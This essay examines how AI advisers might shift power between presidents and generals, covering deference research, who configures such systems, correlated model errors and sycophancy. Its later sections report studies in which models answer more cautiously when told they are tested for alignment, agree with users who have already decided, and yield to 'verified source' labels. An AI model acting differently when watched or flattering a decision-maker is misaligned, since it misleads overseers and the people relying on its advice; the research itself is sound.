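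Officers might also try to supply their judgment in advance, by helping to design and test the AI. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), a paper about AI agents in targeting, accepts that people need not decide every step. But it argues that human judgment exercised too far from the outcome does little for safety or for knowing who is responsible, and it treats how far is too far as one of the debate's most important questions. For strategic advice, the distance could be very large. A general might approve a model's settings two years before a crisis, which would hardly count as giving advice on that crisis.

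### The officers' territory

Sociologists generally describe a profession as an occupation with expert knowledge and a recognised area of work. Andrew Abbott, who studied how professions compete, called this area the profession's jurisdiction. Doctors, for example, know medicine, and the law reserves certain work for them. If pharmacists start to prescribe, doctors lose some of their jurisdiction even though they know as much medicine as before. Officers could likewise lose influence without getting any worse at their work.

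In her 2018 article for War on the Rocks, Risa Brooks described the American officer's professional domain as "the management of violence" and warned that it might shrink because the military increasingly needs technology companies, which makes less of its work distinctively military. The two cultures also clash, because junior employees at technology firms challenge their bosses much more freely than junior officers do. Brooks expected some officers to resist, shirk, or even campaign politically in defence of their profession, and thought these reactions would be worse if officers also saw machines as rivals.

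Brooks's example is General Matthew Ridgway, Army chief of staff early in Eisenhower's presidency. Eisenhower's strategy of massive retaliation threatened a nuclear response to aggression and left the Army with less to do. Drawing on the historian Andrew Bacevich, she writes that Ridgway feared the strategy would end the military's exclusive control over the conduct of war and campaigned extensively against it.

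Ridgway could not easily claim to understand war better than the president, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe. He had a reasonable case that nuclear threats were a poor answer to small wars, but he was also defending the Army's share of the work, and outsiders had trouble separating the two motives. A president who hears from generals that AI can never replace their judgment will have the same difficulty. Much of the writing that supports their view comes from military colleges and service journals, which have a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make the view wrong.

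### Plans for a smaller staff

Others would rather redraw the officers' territory than defend it. Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, argue that military headquarters still follow a pattern from Napoleon's time and are too slow. They want much smaller staffs that work through AI agents, and they compare three designs:

- A Networked Staff keeps today's sections, such as intelligence and logistics, but each has fewer people and its own AI agent.
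- In a Relational Staff, rival groups of agents each produce complete plans within seconds, and a person, most likely the commander, chooses among them.
- In an Adaptive Staff, a small team directs a planning agent, and other agents keep correcting its plans as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a library of more than 200 texts on military doctrine, history and sociology. They asked how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of precision strikes and a landing. Experienced officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people. The Adaptive Staff, inspired by Abbott, had the highest average score at 4.39, compared with 3.90 for the Relational Staff and 3.59 for the Networked Staff.

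These scores are language models' own ratings of descriptions of a headquarters, and nobody ran a real one. Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative". They also report statistically significant differences, but asking the same models more times cannot show that their ratings are right. Their summary puts the Adaptive Staff first in every scenario, although in the detailed comparison Claude's ratings strongly favor the Relational Staff against a landing. According to CSIS's page for the study, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the work and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, whose software the team used.

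The designs are more useful for judging who would gain power. A commander with a Relational Staff could give the AI agents the history and theory he favours and get competing plans back almost at once. He would need his officers less, and fewer of them would be there to disagree with him. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that a commander without enough experience will not know what to ask. A defense secretary could use the system in the commander's place but would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree.

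They also make an exception for the first days of a blockade, when the rules are unclear and a small incident could start a war. They recall the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis and think people placed between the agents could show similar restraint. They still prefer the Adaptive Staff overall.

### What happened in the war games

Language models save time. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) describes Air Force exercises in which AI cut evaluation time from several hours to a few minutes, and a Johns Hopkins laboratory that uses language models to write and review war-game scenarios. It is harder to tell whether they improve plans. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, points out that officers can in principle check whether software correctly identified an enemy vehicle, and retrain it if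 it was wrong, but have no equivalent check for a campaign plan.

Wilcox and Metcalf describe two exercises from July 2025 in which officers' use of AI went badly. In the first, at the Army War College, a team planning for the Pacific used GPT-4o on a classified network. The model quickly produced a plan that looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team built on it, and half an hour into the game they realised it could not work. Even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The delay nearly made them lose the game.

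In the second exercise, Army strategists in training had to recommend a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. But neither the strategists nor the model mentioned Taiwan, an omission the lead instructor noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models cannot reason about situations without precedent because they only extend patterns in their training data.

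One exercise is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially as the students missed Taiwan too. The instructor who noticed the omission had watched earlier classes run the exercise and remembered when Taiwan used to come up. This is some evidence that experience is valuable, but weaker evidence that officers in general are. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They also report that models in earlier trials were unreliable at calculation, geography and keeping track of long exchanges, but accept that the technology has since improved. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would be less likely to leave out ships' need for fuel. One player also deferred to the machine, and a better model might make that problem worse.

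### How future generals would learn

If officers are needed for their experience, they need a way to gain it, and much of it comes from staff work. A captain works out the supplies for a plan, a major compares routes, a colonel argues about the risks, and the one who becomes a general has by then seen many plans go wrong over details. An officer who leaves the planning to AI agents gets a plan but misses that experience. Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge this danger by recalling the adage that plans are worthless but planning is priceless.

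The loss of officers' judgment would take decades to show, because an officer commissioned in 2026 might be advising a president around 2060. Today's generals learned their work before language models existed, so they can automate their headquarters and keep their own judgment. They get faster staffs now, but today's lieutenants would miss the practice that built the generals' judgment. Smaller staffs also leave fewer people to choose from. If one planner in thirty could become a good strategic adviser, a headquarters that trains sixty planners at a time would produce about two from each group, while one that trains fifteen would average one from every two groups.

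The evidence for loss of skill so far comes mostly from civilians. Washington Technology reports that Wharton business school research found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results. Washington Technology also found little evidence that the Pentagon is monitoring how AI affects its own users. A former senior official suggested that the rush to deploy the models explained this lack of monitoring. Hoffman (2026), in *AI and Critical Thinking*, worries that students who rely heavily on AI at university will join the military with weaker critical thinking.

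Wide use of language models makes people's reasoning more alike, according to an Air Force Research Laboratory paper that Washington Technology also describes. This matters for civilian leaders because generals who had all learned to plan with the same model might agree more often, and Enthoven already worried when the chiefs agreed with one another.

AI could also strengthen officers' judgment. A lot of staff work is formatting slides, which teaches officers little about war. Jensen, in American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, expects officers to spend the time AI saves them on "what if" questions. Wars are rare, so most generals have had little practice at running one, and AI could let a major work through more simulated crises in a year than a career now provides. However, students would learn whatever the simulations' designers believed about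 war, and it will be a long time before anyone can compare generals who trained this way with those who did not. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which reports an experiment on target identification, suggests that West Point cadets' training makes them more likely to use AI appropriately, though it could not prove this.

If the training fails, generals would keep their rank and their role in deliberations, but their advice would mostly repeat the model's. A president could then get the same advice directly from the model.

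### What the Australian Army Journal proposes

*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, discusses this problem in more practical detail than most. It uses a framework from Lieutenant General Simon Stuart, the head of the Australian Army, who says the profession rests on jurisdiction, expertise and self-regulation.

On expertise, the article recommends that every rank understand AI and some officers specialise in supervising it, without losing the older skills. It proposes "AI-off" drills, in which staffs work without the software, and exercises in which leaders produce their own courses of action to compare with others. Instructors would also give students plausible but wrong recommendations. The model for this is Australian artillery, where gunners let a computer calculate their firing data, then check it by hand against maps and safety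 limits before they fire. Strategic advice can't be checked against a map, so the nearest equivalent to the gunners' check is probably a second planner who has worked on the problem alone, and a smaller staff might not have one to spare.

The article holds that the commander remains responsible however much of the work is automated. A commander who approves a strike without understanding the reasons for it has no real control over it but may still take the blame for the result. The article therefore recommends systems that record what data and assumptions they used, and that people can override or shut down. Generals would want such records to protect themselves, even though civilians could use them to check the generals' advice.

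The article also describes an older bargain in which soldiers accept that they may have to die, and society in return gives their profession trust and a good deal of autonomy. No AI system or software company can take on that risk of death. Soldiers' acceptance of it is a strong reason to listen to officers about sending people to war, but it doesn't make their estimates of enemy losses more accurate.

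The proposals on self-regulation affect civilian control most directly. The article recommends that the army test its existing rules in war games, write new ones where it finds gaps, and set up ethics boards before a crisis forces it to improvise. It says that the profession must "lead, not wait for, policymakers", though under civilian control. One of its suggested principles is that commanders must be able to explain, challenge and override AI decisions. That is a sensible safeguard for a strike. But if an army applied the same rule to strategic advice, a general could override an AI assessment he disagreed with before the defence minister saw it, and the minister would need a separate rule giving him access to the original.

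## Do officers and leaders defer to AI advice?

A minister who sees an AI's original assessment still has to decide how much to believe it, and all the views above rest on different assumptions about that decision. Echevarria expects leaders to defer to generals who have AI analysis behind them. Those who hope AI would free civilians from their generals assume that leaders will trust it enough to challenge the generals. Those who worry about vendors assume that people mostly accept what the software gives them, while those who defend officers' judgment assume that people don't.

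People sometimes accept a machine's output when their own evidence contradicts it (automation bias), and sometimes reject a machine's advice even when it is better than a human's (algorithm aversion). Most experiments on military personnel concern weapons and targets, so they are only indirect evidence about strategic advice.

### What senior officers say they would trust

In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an Army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers studying there and at the Naval War College. The American military draws its generals and admirals from this group. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute. Each rated nine scenarios, which produced more than 800 ratings.

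The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several attributes of something and use people's ratings to work out how much each attribute matters. The officers read about a large war in which the US Army adopts "a new AI-enabled military technology" against a peer adversary. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, varied nine attributes of the technology: its platform, purpose, precision and autonomy, the civilians it killed, the soldiers it saved, its contribution to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had it. Officers rated their trust in the technology from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

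Mean trust was 0.70 when the technology had maximum precision and 0.59 when its precision was moderate. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, nearly three times that of precision. Going from the fewest deaths to the most cut trust by 0.31, to 0.47. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference.

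Lushenko takes the results as evidence that officers are sceptical. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But most of the average ratings are above neutral, so the officers seem selective about trusting AI rather than hostile to it.

The officers were also rating a technology that an army uses in the field, not an adviser that tells a president whether to fight. Lushenko argues that senior officers probably apply the same considerations at every level of war, so he presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions and invites anyone who disagrees to rerun the survey with strategic wording. Some of the findings, such as the wish to keep a person involved, may well carry over. Precision is harder to carry over, because one officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 percent accurate and nobody can give a president such a figure for a plan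 to end a war.

A month later Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the technology more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed a lot to the mission. Thirty years in the Army could change these attitudes, but if they last, the generals of the 2050s may defer to AI more than today's generals would.

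### Cadets and wrong advice

*What is Human in Judgment?* measured whether people changed their minds on a machine's advice, rather than whether they said they trusted it. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of them 25 or younger and with some university education.

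Half of the rounds were easy enough that a careful person could see the right answer. In those rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These rates include trials in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. In trials with wrong advice, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

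The study also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. It concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. That conclusion is shakier than it looks. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and a four-in-nine chance in each of getting the AI as adviser:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

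The study counts 516 trials, nearly all of them, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right. A cadet who says "enemy", gets the same answer from the AI and sticks with it would count as averse to algorithms. The AI was right about half the time and cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so in a large part of the 44.4 percent counted as aversion, the cadet and the AI probably agreed.

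In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the study, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under stress.

The study cannot prove that training made the cadets harder to mislead, because the researchers did not train some people and leave others untrained. The cadets were also better at the task. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. However, the gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Knowledge of AI did not predict who made the mistake, so if West Point's training helped, it may have done so by teaching careful decision-making in general rather than through its lessons on AI. The gap could also be explained by the kind of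 people who attend West Point.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference. If officers generally behave like this, whoever certifies an AI adviser will strongly influence how far they trust it. The certifier could be the vendor or a Pentagon office, and a general or president would find it hard to check either one's certificate.

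### Israeli soldiers and air strikes

The largest of these studies, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), found aversion to AI advice. Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The paper appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, and Schneier (2026) posted its abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

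*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would harm many civilians. The researchers found no automation bias. The gap between the human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information, which, according to a reader who commented on Schneier's post, consisted of three pieces of source data for each strike. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

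Because explanations affect whether people accept AI advice, whoever controls them gains some power. A vendor that wants officers to accept its system's advice could add reasons to every recommendation, and a general who wants a president to ignore an AI could pass on its conclusion without them. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluations, but an AI strategic adviser's reasons would be much harder to check than three items of intelligence about a building.

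Another of Schneier's readers pointed to a passage in the paper about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified suspected fighters in Gaza. The passage cites reports that operators approved some of its targets in as little as 20 seconds, which doesn't suggest an aversion to AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* says the first reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and attributes the controversy to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Both accounts suggest that soldiers may distrust a machine and still approve what it recommends, because their commander has set a rule or wants more targets quickly. The experiments could not test this, and a survey of operators would miss it because the decision to defer is the commander's.

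People may also ignore an AI's data entirely, although most researchers assume they give it at least some weight. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes a project whose findings point to this possibility. The project put participants through realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force.

### Why strategic advice could be different

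The Army War College team that nearly lost its war game in 2025 by building on GPT-4o's plan was willing to rely on AI. Its members were experienced officers, whereas the cadets who resisted wrong advice about aircraft were students. One anecdote can't outweigh experiments on thousands of people, but differences between the tasks could explain the contrast.

The cadets committed to an answer before they heard the AI's. A president who asks an AI for options often has no answer of his own yet to compare them with. Rejecting a draft plan is also more work than rejecting a strike, because somebody has to write another plan, so a staff in a hurry may keep one it has doubts about.

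The aircraft experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and not errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Errors of omission may matter more with a strategic adviser, which can also influence a president by leaving out options.

The AI in the aircraft experiment was also wrong about half the time, which is far worse than people now expect from a good model. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. As models improve, leaders will have better reasons to trust them but will probably be less alert to their mistakes.

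Political appointees may be more exposed than officers. When two of the same researchers analysed responses from all 9,000 people in their 2022 survey, automation bias followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge. An appointee who uses a chatbot every day but has never studied how chatbots fail might fit this pattern. But the officers and soldiers in these studies were most wary of AI when many civilians could die, which is a risk in nearly every decision to go to war.

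### What it costs to overrule a general

A leader deciding whether to follow advice has to consider both his own opinion of it and what would happen if the public learned he had ignored his generals. Experiments have measured these consequences fairly well.

James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver surveyed 5,500 American adults in 2012 and found that military opposition cut public support for using force abroad by 7 percentage points, while military backing raised it by 3 (*Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes*, Center for a New American Security, 2013). After a series of experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews, they concluded in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (2018) that senior officers can "nudge" public attitudes under certain conditions.

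A 7-point shift in public support can decide whether a president has a majority. If 54 percent of the public supports an intervention, military opposition would reduce that to 47 percent.

Robinson (2018), in *Danger Close*, looked more closely at who moves opinion and how. In December 2016, 1,000 Americans read short news stories in which a president wanted to intervene abroad. The president was a Democrat in some versions and a Republican in others. The military said nothing, backed him or opposed him. Backing added 2 points to public support and opposition took away 8. The opposition came from a serving commander's public statement, a leaked memo or a retired commander on television:

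| Source of military opposition | Change in public support |
|---|---|
| Serving commander's statement | about −5 points |
| Leaked internal memo | nearly −10 points |
| Retired commander on television | nearly −11 points |

Each of the three reduced support, though the sample was too small to show whether their effects differed. A president can order a serving general to keep quiet, but has much less control over leaks and almost none over retired officers.

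Military opposition reduced support for presidents even within their own parties, by about 7 points among Democrats for a Democratic president and nearly 11 among Republicans for a Republican president. Military backing raised Republicans' support for a Democratic president's plan by nearly 11 points, but when the military backed a Republican president, support among Democrats fell by about 9.

The generals in Robinson's study said which side they were on but gave no reasons. Even so, their opposition moved people with high confidence in the military nearly three times as much as it moved the rest. This weakens the case that AI analysis would make generals much harder to overrule, since they are already hard to overrule without offering any analysis. AI could still add to that difficulty, but these results don't show whether it would add 1 point or 10.

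*Bargaining with the Military* (Payne, 2023) describes how presidents deal with public deference to the military. During the Iraq war, an average of 76 percent of Americans had high confidence in the military and 40 percent had high confidence in the presidency. In one survey, 83 percent said that a president at war should "basically follow the advice of the generals", up from 67 percent in 1998. In a 2019 survey, a little over 45 percent said that the president should use forces as senior officers advised even if he disagreed with them. People favor deference more when the president comes from the other party.

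Payne interviewed former officials and commanders and found that Presidents Bush and Obama both used four methods to limit the political damage from disagreeing with their generals. They deferred to the military, traded concessions over troop numbers, turned to other sources of advice, or arranged for the military to recommend what they already wanted. An AI adviser would make it easier to turn elsewhere for advice. It could also help a president bargain by showing which of the generals' demands were inflated. It might not protect him in public, though, because voters may not think a model's support makes up for a general's objection.

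Generals may also have an advantage over AI advisers because they can claim, rightly or wrongly, to speak for the troops, which an AI cannot do. *Do Soldiers Get a Say?*, a study of France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, found that public support for an operation depends significantly on whether people believe the soldiers favour it. This was true in all four countries. People think that willing soldiers fight better, and they dislike sending unwilling ones into danger.

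### The experiment that would settle more

None of these studies puts a leader, a general and an AI in the same decision and lets them disagree. The endorsement experiments have a president and a general but no AI. *Black Box Warfare* compares a human source with an AI source, but the human is an intelligence officer and the question is whether to approve a strike. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on the American public that varied how autonomous a weapon was. Among other things, they measured how much people blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians. A similar design could test how much voters would blame a president who sided with an AI over his generals, or with his generals over an AI.

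A survey of the public would be fairly easy to run. Everyone would read that the president wants to intervene and the generals object, and half would also read that an AI assessment supports the president. Suppose that the AI's support wins back 4 of the 8 points that the generals' opposition costs him. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers would need this many people in each half:

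(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.04² = 2,450

That makes 4,900 in total, fewer than Golby, Dropp and Feaver surveyed in 2012.

The studies above tested officers, cadets, soldiers and the public, but no civilian leaders, who are much harder to study. The nearest evidence comes from the experts in the Carnegie workshop and the business executives in SAP's survey. It is weak because neither group was deciding on a war, and both were describing what they thought they would do.

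Politicians do sometimes take part in experiments. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of Israel's parliament to consider a crisis and varied what they were told about public opinion. The main obstacle is the small number of politicians. Even if all 120 members of Israel's parliament took part, 60 with AI advice and 60 without, by the same formula researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Giving each politician several crises to consider would help, as it did in Lushenko's study of fewer than 100 officers. War games with former ministers would also help, although people who no longer face voters may find it easier to overrule a general.

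The most informative cases would be those in which only two of the leader, the general and the AI agree. If the leader gives way more often when the general and the AI both oppose him than when the general alone does, AI strengthens generals. If he overrules the general more often when the AI sides with him, AI strengthens civilian leaders. If he follows the general whatever the AI recommends, officers' judgment keeps its influence, as its defenders hope. The result might also depend on whether the leader believes the AI reached its view independently of the general's staff.

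## Who sets up the system, and is a second opinion independent?

An AI's view is independent of the general's staff only if the staff has not shaped it, and officers could shape it at several points. Suppose a rival is massing landing craft near an ally's coast, and the president must decide whether to strike them, blockade the port or wait. Before an AI adviser can compare these options, someone has to choose the model, give it data, write its standing instructions (text that tells it how to behave in every conversation) and ask the question. Someone then reads the full answer and decides how much of it to pass on to the president.

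Who does each job depends on where the adviser sits:

| | Inside the general's staff | Beside the president | One vendor's model for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the model** | Pentagon buyers | White House aides | Pentagon buyers, with the vendor deciding on updates |
| **Supplying the data** | Officers | Mostly officers, plus intelligence agencies and public sources | Mostly officers |
| **Writing the instructions** | Officers | Aides | The vendor, then each customer |
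| **Posing the question** | Officers | The president or aides | Officers and aides separately |
| **Reading the full answer** | Officers | The president or aides | Each side reads its own |

Moving the adviser from the general's headquarters to the White House gives civilians four of the five jobs, but officers still supply most of the data. INSS argues that superior decisions now come less from better sensors or faster weapons than from control over the "decision environment". It was writing about foreign enemies, but the point applies equally to a president and his generals.

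### Where the answer can tilt

Language models can differ in how often they choose to strike civilian targets. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which models acted for the countries involved. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. These models are now old, and the gap between current ones may be larger or smaller. Drinkall concludes that whoever selects a model is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A buying office probably makes this choice long before a crisis, with price and security approvals in mind. The Pentagon has already made this choice for Thunderforge, a system that Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril are building to draft and war-game plans, first for the American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe.

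The data given to an AI adviser can bias its advice even if nobody alters the model. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision-support software first turns raw intelligence into a picture of the situation and then ranks courses of action against that picture. An error in the picture therefore carries over into the ranking. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war. He gave them forecasts of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each either "high" or "low". For 17 of the 20 models, the forecast of success had the largest effect. In a real crisis that forecast would come largely from the armed forces, so a general who wanted a strike could get the AI to favour one by giving an optimistic forecast.

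Models also tend to accept data that carry an official label. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note attributing a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the eight, the note overturned between 45 and 88 percent of the answers the model had originally got right. Military reports are full of similar labels. These rates may not carry over from trivia to a thick intelligence file, where other reports might contradict a false one. But an AI adviser may still give too much weight to a figure because an officer has marked it "confirmed".

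A short standing instruction can have a large effect. In half of his trials, Chupilkin put one sentence before the question: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, with a drop in all 20 models, and civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of them. A president would be unlikely to see such a sentence, whether an officer, an aide or the vendor wrote it. The result also suggests a problem with testing an adviser before buying it, because a model that detects a test may give more cautious answers than it later gives the president.

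At the last step, someone can withhold part of the answer. For example, a general might run a model twenty times and pass on only one of the results. Software can also withhold information automatically. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which the company says alerts people when the data meet rules that users have set. If officers set the alert to trigger at 50 landing craft, the president's aides will not get an alert about 40.

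### What agreement is worth

Presidents often take comfort when two advisers agree. How much comfort they should take depends on how the advisers reached their views, and a simplified example shows why. Suppose the crisis comes down to whether the rival would back down under a blockade, and the odds are even. The AI gets such questions right 80 percent of the time and the general 70 percent. Each is as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no. If they judge independently, meaning that one is no likelier to be wrong when the other is, then

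both right: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

both wrong: 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

The two advisers agree 62 percent of the time and are both right 56 percent of the time, so their shared answer is right in about 90 percent of the cases where they agree (0.56 / 0.62). When they agree, the president has good reason to be more confident than if he had heard only one.

Now suppose the general's staff has put the question to the same AI and passed on its answer as the general's own. The general and the AI then always agree, and they are right 80 percent of the time, as often as the AI alone. If the staff copies the AI half the time and thinks for itself the other half, the general and the AI agree in 81 percent of cases and are both right in 68 percent, so when they agree, they are right 84 percent of the time (0.68 / 0.81).

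| How the general's staff works | How often the two agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 62% | 90% |
| Copies the AI half the time | 81% | 84% |
| Always copies the AI | 100% | 80% |

The president hears agreement most often when it means least, and he may not be able to tell which row he is in.

Disagreement is informative too. When the two judge independently and disagree, the AI is right in 0.24 / 0.38, or 63 percent, of cases. A president who wanted only the more likely answer would therefore follow the AI every time, and the general's advice would never change the decision. But presidents usually want to be fairly sure before they use force. If a president will order the blockade only when he is at least 75 percent sure that it will work, the AI's "yes" is enough by itself, but the general's "no" lowers his confidence to 63 percent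 and stops the blockade. An independent general would stop it in 38 percent of the cases in which the AI said yes, while a general whose staff copied the AI would never do so.

This supports the case for officers' judgment, because a general who is less accurate than the AI can still have real influence if he reaches his own view. If he lets the AI write his advice, his accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, but he loses his influence over the decision.

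The example leaves a lot out. Real choices have more than two answers, the odds are rarely even, and nobody knows how often a general or an AI is right about blockades.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Giving the White House a model from a different company would help less than one might hope, because language models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

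Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same in much newer models. Their task is close to the example above, since a model had to say which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always failed together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation:

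n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

So a president who consulted all three would get about as much evidence as one and a half independent advisers would provide. In the blockade example, two AIs that were each right 80 percent of the time and made independent errors would be right in 94 percent of the cases where they agreed. With an error correlation of 0.56, they would be right in 85 percent of those cases.

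Forecasting is closer to strategic advice than picking the better of two texts is. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, put 568 questions about world events to GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These figures probably overstate the difference. Spiro counts the distance between a forecast and what happened as an error, so two forecasters who sensibly said 50 percent to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from other research. But all three models overestimated how often the events would happen. If a president asks several models whether a rival will invade, and they all share this bias, he will hear several exaggerated warnings and may take each as confirming the others.

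Adding more models doesn't solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 study, found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others outvoted it too often. A president deciding on war would have even less chance of knowing which model to believe.

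Choosing a more independent second model is possible, though. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the best team of forecasters among five models. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro barely hurt the team's performance, because each could stand in for the other. Dropping Grok 4 hurt performance most, although it was only the third most accurate alone, because its forecasts differed more from the rest. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) found that a weighted combination of 15 models forecast better than any one of them. But the weights came from 160 questions whose answers were already known, and no comparable set of questions exists for blockades.

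A weaker model may even give a better second opinion than a strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models shared few errors with small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (the correlation was only 0.07). In the blockade example, when a small model that is right 66 percent of the time agrees with the main AI, their shared answer is right in about 87 percent of cases, slightly more than with the strong but similar model. An aide might still hesitate to recommend a weaker model to a president.

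A model's brand is a poor guide to whether it will make different errors from another model. Grok 4 differed from its rivals in one study, but its successor shared many of their errors in another study, on a different task. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) suggest a test of independence that doesn't need a record of past wars. They collected ordinary written answers from 38 models and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair's texts shared, based on how well the texts compressed together. The most different pairs shared about half as much excess error on other tasks as the most similar pairs. They recommend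 comparing whole systems, including instructions, memory and tools, because copies of one model can behave differently and different models can behave alike. With the Pentagon's permission, an aide could run this comparison on its system and the White House's.

### Models that agree with the person asking

A model can also lose its independence during the conversation by agreeing with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models for yes-or-no advice on everyday decisions such as naming a cat or taking a job. When the user said he had already settled on an option, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. Newer models were less swayed when a user sought approval by ending a question with "right?", but they agreed readily when the question ended with "maybe?". Training seems to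 have changed how models respond to one phrasing more than it has reduced their general tendency to agree. A president who writes that he has settled on a blockade is therefore more likely to be told it is a good idea than one who asks which of three options is best.

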